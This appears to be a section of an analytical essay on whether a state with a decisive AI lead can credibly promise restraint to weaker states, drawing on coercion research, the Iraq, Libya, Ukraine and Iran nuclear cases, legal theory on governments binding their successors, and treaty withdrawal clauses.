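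These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. A weak state will rarely threaten a stronger one unless it has good reason to expect success, while a strong state can risk a threat that might fail. The data also leave out governments that give way at a hint, before anyone makes an explicit threat. Sechser cautions that simple comparisons are no substitute for an analysis that controls for other differences between the cases. One of his comparisons also fits poorly with the assurance dilemma. Threats made with a show of force succeeded half the time, while threats made without one succeeded only an eighth of the time. If making a threat more believable usually ruined the assurance, the gap should not be so large.

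The measured success rate of threats also depends on how success is defined. Pauly finds 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes by threatening sanctions or force, and scores 15 as successes. But he counts any concession as a success, even a temporary one, whereas Sechser requires full compliance.

Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* reviews a book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who argues that American threats lost their effect once drones, contractors and a volunteer army reduced the sacrifice war required, because threatening a war that requires little sacrifice shows little determination. In her data, American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. The data cover only 19 threats, so a few judgements can decide the result. When Sechser reclassified three Cold War cases that he thought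 she had scored too generously, the Cold War rate fell to 27 percent.

His review also lists explanations for the failures of strong states that don't involve assurances. These states may ask for too much, such as that a government give up power. They may misjudge how determined their opponents are, or their reluctance to kill civilians may give an enemy a way to hamper their operations. The low success rates are therefore only weak evidence for the assurance dilemma. Pauly's case studies are stronger evidence because they draw on records of what leaders said in private, though they cover only four countries.

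### What restraint under constraint reveals

Patell and Guest question whether a weaker state can judge the leader by its past behavior, since conduct before a decisive lead may not predict conduct after it. Yoder adds that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to hide them while others can still obstruct its rise, so it behaves much as one with friendly aims would. His example is China in the early 2000s, which had done little to challenge the existing order. American observers could not tell whether China accepted that order or was waiting to challenge it, and the United States hedged against both possibilities.

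An invented example shows how weak this evidence can be. Suppose a weaker state thinks the leader is equally likely to be principled or an opportunist. A principled leader would leave a weaker neighbour alone in 95 percent of disputes. An opportunist would do so in 90 percent if others could punish it, but in only 20 percent if they could not. Each time the leader shows restraint, the weaker state can update its estimate with Bayes' rule.

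| What the weaker state has seen | Probability that the leader is principled |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Restraint in one dispute, when others could punish the leader | 51% |
| Restraint in ten such disputes | 63% |
| Restraint in one dispute, when no one could punish the leader | 83% |

A leading state's restraint reveals more about its intentions when it has nothing to fear than when it is under pressure. The best evidence about a state is therefore what it did when others could do least to stop it. Yoder notes that a declining state has probably already revealed its preferences at the peak of its power. By this reasoning, American conduct after the collapse of the Soviet Union, including in Iraq and Libya, is better evidence of how the United States would use an AI lead than its conduct during the Cold War.

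### Iraq, 2002–03

In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The order, Resolution 687, was legally binding and also assured Iraq that the ban on its exports would end once the Council agreed that it had disarmed. Over the following years the United States made clear that it wanted Saddam Hussein gone, and in 1998 Congress wrote that aim into law. In November 2002 the Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and threatened "serious consequences" if it did not. The resolution contained no assurance that Saddam could stay in power if he complied. He let the inspectors return. In March 2003 President Bush gave him 48 hours to leave the country, and then invaded.

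Saddam had lost faith in the assurance long before. Pauly quotes him telling his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Cebul and colleagues quote his minister Tariq Aziz telling the UN inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not.

Saddam may not have believed the threat either. Cebul and colleagues cite some evidence that he expected other powers to restrain the United States, and Chamberlain's research suggests that he expected a few bombs, not an occupation. The case is also better evidence of the effect of American aims than of American strength. Whether strong or weak, a government that openly wants to remove a ruler cannot easily persuade him that disarming will save him. American strength mattered because it made removing Saddam practical.

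### Libya, 2003 and 2011

Qaddafi received a better assurance. According to Cebul and colleagues, he repeatedly asked for and obtained assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him. Pauly writes that American and British negotiators made this believable by keeping people who might have wrecked the deal out of the talks and by showing the Libyans intelligence from inside the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. They shared the intelligence so that Libya could see that its confession would reveal nothing new.

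On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would disarm. US President George W. Bush and British Prime Minister Tony Blair welcomed the decision in public statements, but there was no treaty. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Qaddafi, and the Security Council authorized the use of force to protect civilians. The air campaign that followed helped to topple him.

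Pauly regards this as a broken promise, and Cebul and colleagues say it was arguably one. American and British officials could reply that nobody had promised to stand by while Qaddafi attacked his own people, but that defence would not reassure a ruler who is deciding whether to disarm and wants to know whether he will survive. In 2018, after the American national security adviser recommended the "Libya model" for North Korea, North Korean vice foreign minister Choe Son-hui answered that her country had made great sacrifices to build its strength so that it would avoid Libya's fate.

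The Libyan case is evidence against the claim that a very strong state can never make its assurances believed. The assurance to Libya lasted until an unexpected chance arose to remove Qaddafi easily. Disarmament may not have decided the outcome, though, since Libya's nuclear programme had made little technical progress.

### Ukraine's Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with a large part of its nuclear arsenal. On 5 December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine, which was joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to coerce it economically. The memorandum took effect when it was signed, and the United States Senate never voted on it. It provided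 for consultations if questions arose about these commitments, but did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The three powers promised to seek help from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

Ukraine had sent the last nuclear warheads to Russia by mid-1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had made no promises.

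Of the three cases, Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders is closest to the situation of an AI leader, because power shifted after the promise was made. In the mid-1990s Russia depended on Western credit and lost a war against separatists in Chechnya. Respecting Ukraine's borders then required little sacrifice and was weak evidence of what Russia would do after it had rebuilt its army. Ukraine had meanwhile given up the nuclear weapons on its territory, a possible deterrent. Their deterrent value is disputed, because Moscow still controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain independent control of the weapons.

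Strength alone does not explain why Russia broke its promise to Ukraine. The United States signed the same assurances and was far stronger than Russia throughout, yet it did not attack Ukraine. Both states could have broken the promise, but only Russia wanted Ukrainian territory.

Pauly names Libya, Iran, Ukraine and, by some accounts, Iraq as states whose opponents went back on assurances about nuclear programmes. His list does not include Kazakhstan and Belarus, which also gave up Soviet warheads. These cases are not a fair sample, because promises that governments keep attract little attention and weaker states seldom accept the promises that look least reliable. A weaker state can learn from the record that powerful states sometimes break promises they made sincerely years earlier, but not how often they do so.

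### Can a reputation for restraint make up for strength?

Cebul and colleagues argue that a strong state can make its assurances more believable by acquiring a reputation for restraint, which it does by keeping its agreements and making no further demands on those who comply. In their experiment, this reputation raised the credibility of assurances more than military superiority lowered it, and it did not make threats less credible. They conclude that the strongest states need such a reputation most.

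Their historical example is Otto von Bismarck. After defeating Austria in 1866, he took no Austrian territory, and after defeating France in 1871, he built a network of treaties to persuade the other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. This helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for about two decades, but his successors undid his work. The reassurance was selective, since Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine, and the French never forgave it. Bismarck also had to be careful because the other great powers could have combined against him.

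The experiment did not test whether such a reputation would survive a large rise in power. Respondents learned how China had treated Vietnam and which side was now stronger, but not whether China had become much stronger since then. The researchers found no sign that a good record helps a strong state more or less than a weak one, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

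In theory, a reputation for restraint can work in two ways. It may show what a state wants, or it may be an asset the state would lose by breaking its word. Cebul and colleagues concede that information about a state's intentions cannot solve a commitment problem caused by shifting power, but they think a reputation might if it is valuable enough.

An unprecedented lead would make the leader's reputation less valuable to it. Suppose other states' trust is worth 1 to the leader in each future year, and the leader values each year at 90 percent of the one before. Its reputation is then worth 9 in total, enough to deter a betrayal that would gain it 5. If a decisive lead in AI reduces its need for others, so that their trust is worth only 0.2 a year, its reputation is worth 1.8, too little to deter the same betrayal.

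Some evidence suggests that restraint can outlast the pressure that produced it. In 1962 President Kennedy promised in a letter to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly argues that this promise mattered more to Khrushchev than the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. The United States still did not invade in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Cuba had lost its protector. It may have had little to gain by then. But a weaker state could reasonably see the decision not to invade in that decade as better evidence of restraint than anything the United States did about Cuba while Soviet missiles could reach American cities.

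A state that leads in AI could build a record of restraint as its lead grows, by leaving weaker states alone at each stage even though it could exploit them. But an opportunist that expected an even larger lead would have reason to do the same until then. Weaker states would therefore learn how the leader behaves at each level of power only after it had reached that level, and they would never have evidence of how it would behave at the next one.

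## Whether a government can bind itself and its successors

A weaker state that trusts the AI leader's present government still has to worry about the next one. The leader could try to ease this worry by writing its pledge into law, so that later governments inherit it. But a state that makes a law can usually repeal it, and philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state can give up that power.

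### Hobbes's argument and Hart's answer

Thomas Hobbes thought that a government could not bind itself. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign, whether a king or an assembly, is not subject to its own laws, because it can repeal any law that troubles it, and anyone who can become free at will is already free. He concludes that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

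The word "onely" limits the argument to promises made to oneself. A borrower cannot cancel his own debt, because only the lender can release him. A treaty likewise gives another state the right to release the promiser, so the argument does not apply to the treaty itself, but it does apply to the domestic law that is supposed to make later governments respect the treaty. Hobbes objected to treaties for a different reason, that promises are only words if no power enforces them.

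The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that logic settles whether a lawmaker can bind itself. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguishes two ways a lawmaker can be all-powerful. A lawmaker with "continuing" omnipotence is never bound by its own earlier laws, so it cannot limit itself permanently. One with "self-embracing" omnipotence can limit itself permanently, and so can use that omnipotence only once. Hart compares this with the old puzzle of whether an all-powerful God could destroy his own omnipotence. Which kind a legislature has depends on the rule that the country's judges and officials in fact accept. In Britain they accept that Parliament can always repeal its own laws, but another country could accept a different rule.

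Hobbes therefore mistook one possible arrangement for the only one. But Hart's answer makes a legal commitment depend on the people who apply the law. He grants that people can always break or repudiate a rule, and that the rule ceases to exist if enough of them do so for long enough. A weaker state that relies on a law in the leader's country therefore relies on that country's judges, civil servants and officers to refuse orders that violate that law.

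### Ulysses and his crew

Spinoza had already described this reliance on other people, in a passage that the political theorist Jon Elster quotes at the start of an essay on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. Spinoza thought that kings do something similar when they instruct their judges to apply the law even against the king's own commands. Hobbes's argument does not apply to Ulysses, because he cannot release himself once he is tied up. His crew can release him, but they have a strong reason not to, because they would drown if they let him steer.

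Elster helped make Ulysses a standard image of political self-restraint in an earlier book, but later decided he had taken the comparison too seriously. Ulysses was one person guarding against his own future temptation, whereas a society contains groups with different aims, and those who write a constitution are often trying to restrain somebody else. Elster partly credits this change of mind to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others.

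Seip's remark is too sweeping, since a government may accept limits on itself to get a loan or end a war. But it helps explain which limits last. A limit is more likely to survive if a group inside the state benefits from it and has the power to defend it. Ulysses's crew had a stake in keeping him tied up, but the officials of a dominant state may have no similar stake in the safety of foreigners.

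### Why lenders came to trust the English Crown

The best-known historical case of successful self-binding concerns government borrowing. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how English kings treated their lenders before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and did not repay the loan until 1628.

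A king who wanted to borrow again had some reason to repay his debts, but North and Weingast argue that concern for reputation is often not enough to ensure repayment. Medieval rulers tended to repudiate their debts or seize their lenders' wealth once they found another source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale. War had a similar effect, because a ruler whose survival was at stake cared little about his credit in ten years' time. A government that believed its survival depended on an AI race might reason the same way.

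After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Wealthy people, including many potential lenders, had representatives in Parliament who could block a default. Parliament also set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large loan to form the Bank of England, which then managed government borrowing. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have struggled to draw on its current loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, and North and Weingast take this increase as a sign that lenders now believed the Crown's promises.

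North and Weingast argue that Parliament did not repeat the king's abuses because no single body could act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorize it, and independent courts protected property against both. In 1641, the opposition had also destroyed much of the royal machinery for seizing wealth, and many interests could be expected to resist rebuilding it. The arrangement also suited the king because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

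Critics dispute how much changed in 1688. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790*, found that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection. Other historians argue that the most important changes in taxation came earlier and more gradually.

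Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts part of this criticism but still sees 1688 as a turning point. He thinks the later Stuart kings lacked credibility mainly when they promised to respect Parliament's rights, and that Parliament responded by keeping them short of money. It had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It granted William III the customs revenue for two periods of six months, then for periods of one, four and five years. Cox estimates how much of each king's income Parliament could threaten to end, giving less weight to more distant threats. The share rose from about 7 percent under James to 69 percent under William. By 1700 tax receipts were three times their average between 1665 and 1685, because Parliament was more willing to grant money it could later withhold.

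Sussman and Yafeh's evidence weakens the claim that good institutions quickly lower a government's borrowing costs, but it does less damage to the claim that lenders became willing to lend far more. This is discouraging for an AI leader, because even a thorough reform of a country's institutions may take decades to reassure outsiders fully. Cox's version suggests a better model for a pledge, in which the promiser depends on a grant that others must keep renewing, although this would work only while the leader still needed something from them.

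England's lenders were also protected by a voice in Parliament, which foreign governments lacked. In 1701 England had promised its allies against Louis XIV not to make a separate peace. After an election in 1710 brought the Tories to power, the new government negotiated secretly with France and in 1712 ordered its army to stop fighting while its allies fought on. The same government kept borrowing, and by North and Weingast's figures its debt rose from £21.4 million in 1710 to £36.2 million in 1714. British institutions made promises to lenders believable without doing the same for promises to allies.

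### Can a legislature bind the next one?

The legal scholar David Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, argues that the revolution of 1688 moved the problem of self-binding from the Crown to Parliament without solving it. Parliament could not bind itself either, since it may, in the words of the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, "make or unmake any law whatever". Law's example was Britain's membership of the European Union, which he thought British courts would let Parliament end. Parliament did so, and Britain left in 2020.

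In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not begin the withdrawal without an act of Parliament. Parliament passed one within two months. Requiring a legislature's approval protects a commitment when only ministers change their minds, but not when the legislature agrees with them.

A government can try to bind its successors through entrenchment, a legal rule that stops them from repealing a law or commitment in the ordinary way. Hart discusses whether Parliament might be able to change the procedure its successors must use to legislate on a subject, for instance by requiring a referendum, even if it cannot forbid them to legislate on it. He imagines a law that fixes a minimum wage for engineers and prevents any later law on their pay from taking effect without their union's consent. This would protect the wage almost as well as a law fixing it permanently. Hart thought British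 law had not settled whether such a rule would work, and that a court would one day have to decide. Tucker, in *Uncertainty in the rule of recognition*, builds on Hart's theory to argue that Parliament's lawmaking power has limits.

If Hart's device worked, an AI leader could in principle give the role of the engineers' union to a foreign state or an international body, whose consent would then be needed for any later law that loosened the pledge. This would meet Hobbes's objection, because someone else would have the power to release the leader from its pledge. But the arrangement would be highly controversial politically, and its strength would depend on the leader's own courts.

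South Africa shows how such a rule can fail. Its founding act of 1909 required a two-thirds majority of both houses of parliament, sitting together, to take the vote away from Coloured men in the Cape on grounds of race. In 1951 the government tried to move Coloured voters to a separate roll by an ordinary law, and the country's highest court struck the law down. The government then enlarged both the court and the senate, filled the senate with supporters, and passed the measure by two-thirds in 1956. The enlarged court upheld it. The two-thirds rule had delayed the change by about five years.

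American scholars have debated whether Congress should be able to entrench ordinary laws. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2002 that the traditional rule against entrenchment has no good basis in the Constitution or in democratic theory. Legislatures already constrain their successors when they borrow money, sign long contracts or build dams, and Posner and Vermeule saw no difference in kind between these acts and a law that openly limits later legislatures. John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied that entrenchment is different because a majority that may soon lose an election could use it to keep its policies in force against the wishes of later voters. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport would allow entrenchment if a supermajority enacts it.

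The critics are more convincing about ordinary policy. A later Congress can choose to pay off a debt or tear down a dam, even if this is expensive, while an entrenched law would deny it the choice. Posner and Vermeule's examples are still useful to an AI leader, because a government that can't forbid its successors to break a promise may still be able to ensure that they would lose a lot by breaking it.

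Law identifies another obstacle in the United States, which is that a constitution can give a government powers that it is not allowed to surrender. In 1977 the Supreme Court stopped New York and New Jersey from going back on a promise to holders of Port Authority bonds. It said it would enforce financial promises but not promises to give up an essential power of government. A pledge not to use an AI advantage looks much more like the second kind. Law also warns against "overcommitment", in which a government disables itself permanently and goes further than it needed to be credible. An AI leader would face this problem if it bound itself for good and a rival then broke its side of the bargain.

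### How the United States leaves its treaties

Congress can override a treaty within the United States by passing a later statute, because courts treat treaties and statutes as equal in rank. The United States still owes the other state what it promised. An 1880 treaty with China let Chinese labourers who were already in the United States leave and return freely. In 1888 Congress cancelled the certificates that allowed them to return, while thousands of them were abroad. One of them, Chae Chan Ping, was on a ship to San Francisco at the time. In his case, the Supreme Court agreed in 1889 that the new law contradicted the treaty, but upheld it. The Court added that a government cannot give away its power to exclude foreigners.

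A president can often end a treaty without Congress. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would terminate the defence treaty with Taiwan under the treaty's exit clause. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that he needed the legislature's approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but a majority did not agree on the reason. Four justices thought the question belonged to the political branches. Justice Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a whole had not yet opposed the president. The decision left presidents free in practice to withdraw from treaties on their own. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

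Congress has tried to close this gap for NATO. A provision of the defence authorization act of December 2023 forbids a president to withdraw without either the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. A president who left anyway would be defying Congress, so Powell's reason for avoiding a decision would no longer apply. But the courts might still decline to hear the case. And when the first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without observing a notice period that Congress had imposed, the Justice Department held that Congress could not restrict the president in this way.

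The NATO provision has two further weaknesses that would matter for a pledge of restraint. A later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary law, and a president could obey it fully while refusing to help an ally under attack, because it governs only membership. Similarly, a statute that kept the AI leader inside a treaty would do little for a weaker state if the leader's government stopped doing what the treaty required.

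### The Iran nuclear deal

On 9 March 2015, while the United States and five other powers were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 Republican senators published a letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that a deal without the approval of Congress would be merely an agreement between President Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and said that a change of government does not release a state from its international obligations.

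Iran and the other powers concluded the nuclear deal in July 2015. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and to accept close inspection. In return, the other powers lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The Obama administration did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty because it had no hope of getting the required two-thirds majority. It described the deal as a set of political commitments, not a legally binding agreement.

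The deal did contain one almost automatic penalty, which Patell and Guest cite as a partial precedent for self-executing punishments. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions on Iran would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This "snapback" mechanism meant that a veto could not protect Iran. If the United States broke its side of the deal, however, Iran could complain or stop complying, but the only sanctions it could restore through snapback were those against itself.

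On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, which he had campaigned against, and began to restore American sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's nuclear limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran kept to the limits for another year, while European governments tried to preserve some of the trade Iran had expected. It then began to exceed the limits step by step, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

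When the Biden administration tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021, Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not leave again. American officials answered that no president could bind a successor. In a joint statement with European leaders that October, Biden did promise to stay in the deal as long as Iran complied, but his promise covered only his own term. Iran also sought protection that did not depend on American law. It reportedly asked to store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could restart enrichment quickly if the United States left. The talks stalled in 2022, and the missing guarantee was one of several disputes.

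Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks with Iran. On 13 June, two days before the next round, Israel attacked Iran, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback mechanism, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. On 28 February 2026, again during negotiations, the United States and Israel began a larger attack that killed Khamenei.

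In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly uses the bargaining over Iran's programme to show that assurances can make coercion work. The 2015 deal supports him, since Iran accepted limits that years of pressure alone had not secured. But the assurance lasted less than three years before a later government withdrew from the deal. The government that gave the assurance had kept its word, so the failure required no deceit by the deal's negotiators.

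The senators had warned Iran, but it signed anyway, probably in part because it was giving up less than Libya had. It kept its scientists, some of its centrifuges and the right to enrich, and could return to its earlier position within a few years. This kept the deal's risk tolerable for a while, but it did not protect Iran from attack.

A formal treaty would not necessarily have lasted longer, because after *Goldwater* Trump could probably have left a treaty on his own too. Approval by two-thirds of the Senate would still have helped, mainly because it would have required many Republicans to support the deal, which would have made it politically harder for a Republican president to leave. The vote would have been evidence that both parties wanted the deal, which matters more to a foreign government than the deal's legal form.

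### Do promises outlast the leaders who made them?

In 2009, the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel published a study of when states broke their alliance commitments during much of the twentieth century. They distinguished new leaders who relied on the same groups in society as their predecessors from those who relied on different ones. A change to a leader with different supporters made a broken alliance more likely in non-democracies but made no clear difference in democracies.

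Their explanation is that groups in society gain unequally from a foreign policy, so a leader with new supporters has reason to change it, but democratic institutions make change slower and harder. These institutions may make a democracy that leads in AI more reliable, but the Iran deal suggests that they don't protect every promise equally. The United States was a democracy in 2018, but one person could end the deal, so the institutions that usually slow such changes did little to protect it. A weaker state should therefore look at how many people must agree before the leading state can abandon a particular promise.

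Alliances are also easier to sustain than restraint towards a rival. An ally usually offers something in return, such as bases or troops, and its supporters in the other country may defend the alliance. A pledge not to dominate an adversary will have fewer domestic defenders, and their number may fall as the gains from breaking it grow.

### How much risk of a change of aims a rival can accept

A type shift is a change in a state's aims after it has made a promise. It can come from an election, a coup or a change of mind among the same leaders. Patell and Guest point out that standard models of signalling assume a state's aims stay fixed, so a rival only has to discover them. They also think a rival may expect the aims of a state leading in AI to become more aggressive as it nears dominance, because nobody in its government will have held so much power before.

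In an appendix they work out how large a risk of this kind a rival can accept. The rival must decide now whether to start a preventive war, in which it would lose *c*. If it holds back, it loses nothing if the leader remains restrained, but loses a larger amount, *V*, if the leader has turned aggressive by the time it gains a decisive advantage. If the probability of that change is *p*, the rival's average loss from holding back is *pV*. It therefore holds back only if *pV* is no more than *c*, which means that *p* can be at most *c*/*V*. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 20 percent.

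A small yearly risk adds up quickly. If the dominant state has a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, and would not turn back, the chance that it has turned aggressive is 18.5 percent after four years and 22.6 percent after five.

| Chance each year that the leader turns aggressive | Year in which the total chance passes 20% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 23rd |
| 2% | 12th |
| 5% | 5th |
| 10% | 3rd |

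Initial doubts shorten these periods. If the rival already thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the leader is aggressive and hiding it, a further risk of 5 percent a year takes the total past 20 percent in the third year instead of the fifth. The rival also has to decide before the leader gains its advantage, so it will compare the limit with the total risk it expects by then. It may therefore attack a leader whose aims have not yet changed.

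If the leader faced a lasting penalty for breaking its promise, large enough to deter even an aggressive government, the rival could ignore the risk of a type shift. The 20 percent threshold therefore matters only when the penalty is too small, or when a new government can cancel it as easily as an American president left the Iran deal.

Patell and Guest add that a rival may not need the promise to last forever. If it expects to catch up in AI or find another source of strength, the leader's restraint has to hold only until then. If the leader has a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, a rival that expects to catch up within four years can reasonably wait, while one that expects to need ten years faces a 40 percent chance that the leader will turn aggressive first.

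## Treaty withdrawal clauses

A weaker state that is unsure how long the AI leader's promise will last would at least want warning before it ends. A treaty can provide this through a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a notice period. The clause also makes clear from the start that parties can leave, and scholars disagree about how much this weakens a commitment. Several states have used such clauses to leave arms control treaties since 2001.

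### How a state lawfully leaves a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for withdrawing from treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, which applies to states whatever they have signed. Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree.

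If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that withdraws on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. The wording is vague because the drafters disagreed. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, recounts that one drafter, Humphrey Waldock, wanted a list that would have let states leave alliances and most trade agreements, but not treaties on boundaries, peace or disarmament. A pledge of restraint by the state leading in AI looks most like disarmament, so Waldock's list would have made a treaty containing that pledge permanent if it had no exit clause. The final text has no such list, so the state could argue that its treaty was more like an alliance.

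In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that no party can renounce the covenant, and the Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. In 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the covenant, apparently accepting that it was still a party. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes similar episodes in international organizations. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, although neither body's charter provided for withdrawal. They came back within a few years, accepted the fiction that they had only paused their membership, and often paid part of the dues they had missed. The lack of an exit clause did not stop them from leaving and affected them mainly when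 they wanted to return, which a dominant state might never need to do.

Withdrawal is only one of the ways in which a treaty can stop protecting the states that rely on it.

| | What happens | Warning for the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A party announces that it is leaving and must comply until the notice runs out | The notice period |
| Breach | A party violates the treaty while still belonging to it | None |
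| Suspension | Obligations stop for a time and can resume later | Often little |
| Expiry | The treaty reaches the end of its fixed term | The whole term |

If one state violates a provision essential to the purpose of a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end the treaty. It should normally give three months' notice so that the accused state can object. A dominant state that wanted to leave faster than the withdrawal clause allowed would therefore have a motive to accuse its partner of a breach.

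A dominant state could also argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal on this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A government that signed a treaty about powerful AI could hardly claim later that it had not foreseen powerful AI.

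Withdrawal ends only future obligations under the treaty. A state that withdraws remains responsible for earlier breaches and must still obey rules that apply independently of the treaty. A state leading in AI that left a treaty of restraint could not lawfully invade another state, because the UN Charter would still forbid it. The general rules on economic pressure and political interference are much vaguer, so a specific pledge would matter most there.

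### The "supreme interests" formula

Most withdrawal clauses do not require a state to explain why it is leaving. According to Helfer, the usual notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs naming the treaty and the date. Arms control treaties tend to require more, and many use wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968) is the best-known withdrawal clause. To withdraw, a state must decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must then give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. After three months, the treaty no longer bars it from building nuclear weapons.

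The withdrawing state itself decides whether this strict-sounding condition is met, so lawyers call the clause self-judging. The legal scholar Abram Chayes pointed out in 1972, in a passage Helfer quotes, that the state decides whether the events are extraordinary, whether they concern the treaty and whether they threaten its supreme interests. In a 2008 case between Djibouti and France about a treaty on judicial assistance, the International Court of Justice held that a state must still use a self-judging clause in good faith. But the court can rule only on states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state leading in AI could refuse to accept it.

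The formula is still of some use because it requires a withdrawing state to give its reasons in public, where its citizens and allies can examine them, and gives the Security Council three months to respond with diplomacy or sanctions. It is more useful against a small state than a large one, because the United States and China, the most likely AI leaders, can each veto any Council resolution about their own withdrawal.

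### Does an exit clause weaken a promise?

A treaty promise looks like a poor commitment if the state that made it can lawfully withdraw on three months' notice. The British lawyer Wilfred Jenks, whom Helfer cites, called treaty withdrawal "a mask for anarchy". Helfer warns that a state may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that its partners, foreseeing this, may invest less in the treaty.

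A state can also extract concessions by threatening to leave a treaty. In the 1960s the United States gave notice that it would quit the Warsaw Convention, which limited how much airlines had to pay injured passengers. After obtaining higher limits, the United States withdrew the notice before it took effect. A state that leads in AI could make such a threat every few years, and the weaker parties would have to decide each time how much to concede to keep it in the treaty.

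Defenders of exit clauses reply that without them there might be no treaty, or only a shallow one. Suppose a dominant state thinks a treaty has a 70 percent chance of benefiting it by 4 units and a 30 percent chance of harming it by 12. If it can never leave, its expected gain from joining is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8, so it stays out. If it can leave when the treaty turns out badly, and so lose only 2, its expected gain is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2, so it signs.

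The weaker state has to consider the 30 percent chance that the leader withdraws. Suppose it also gains 4 if the treaty lasts but loses 5 if the leader withdraws, because it has shelved weapons or opened its networks in the meantime. Signing is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.3 to the weaker state, and the exit clause has made both sides better off. If it would lose 50 instead of 5, signing is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 50 = −12.2. The insurance argument works when the weaker state can recover from the leader's withdrawal, but it may not be able to when the treaty restrains a state on the way to a decisive advantage.

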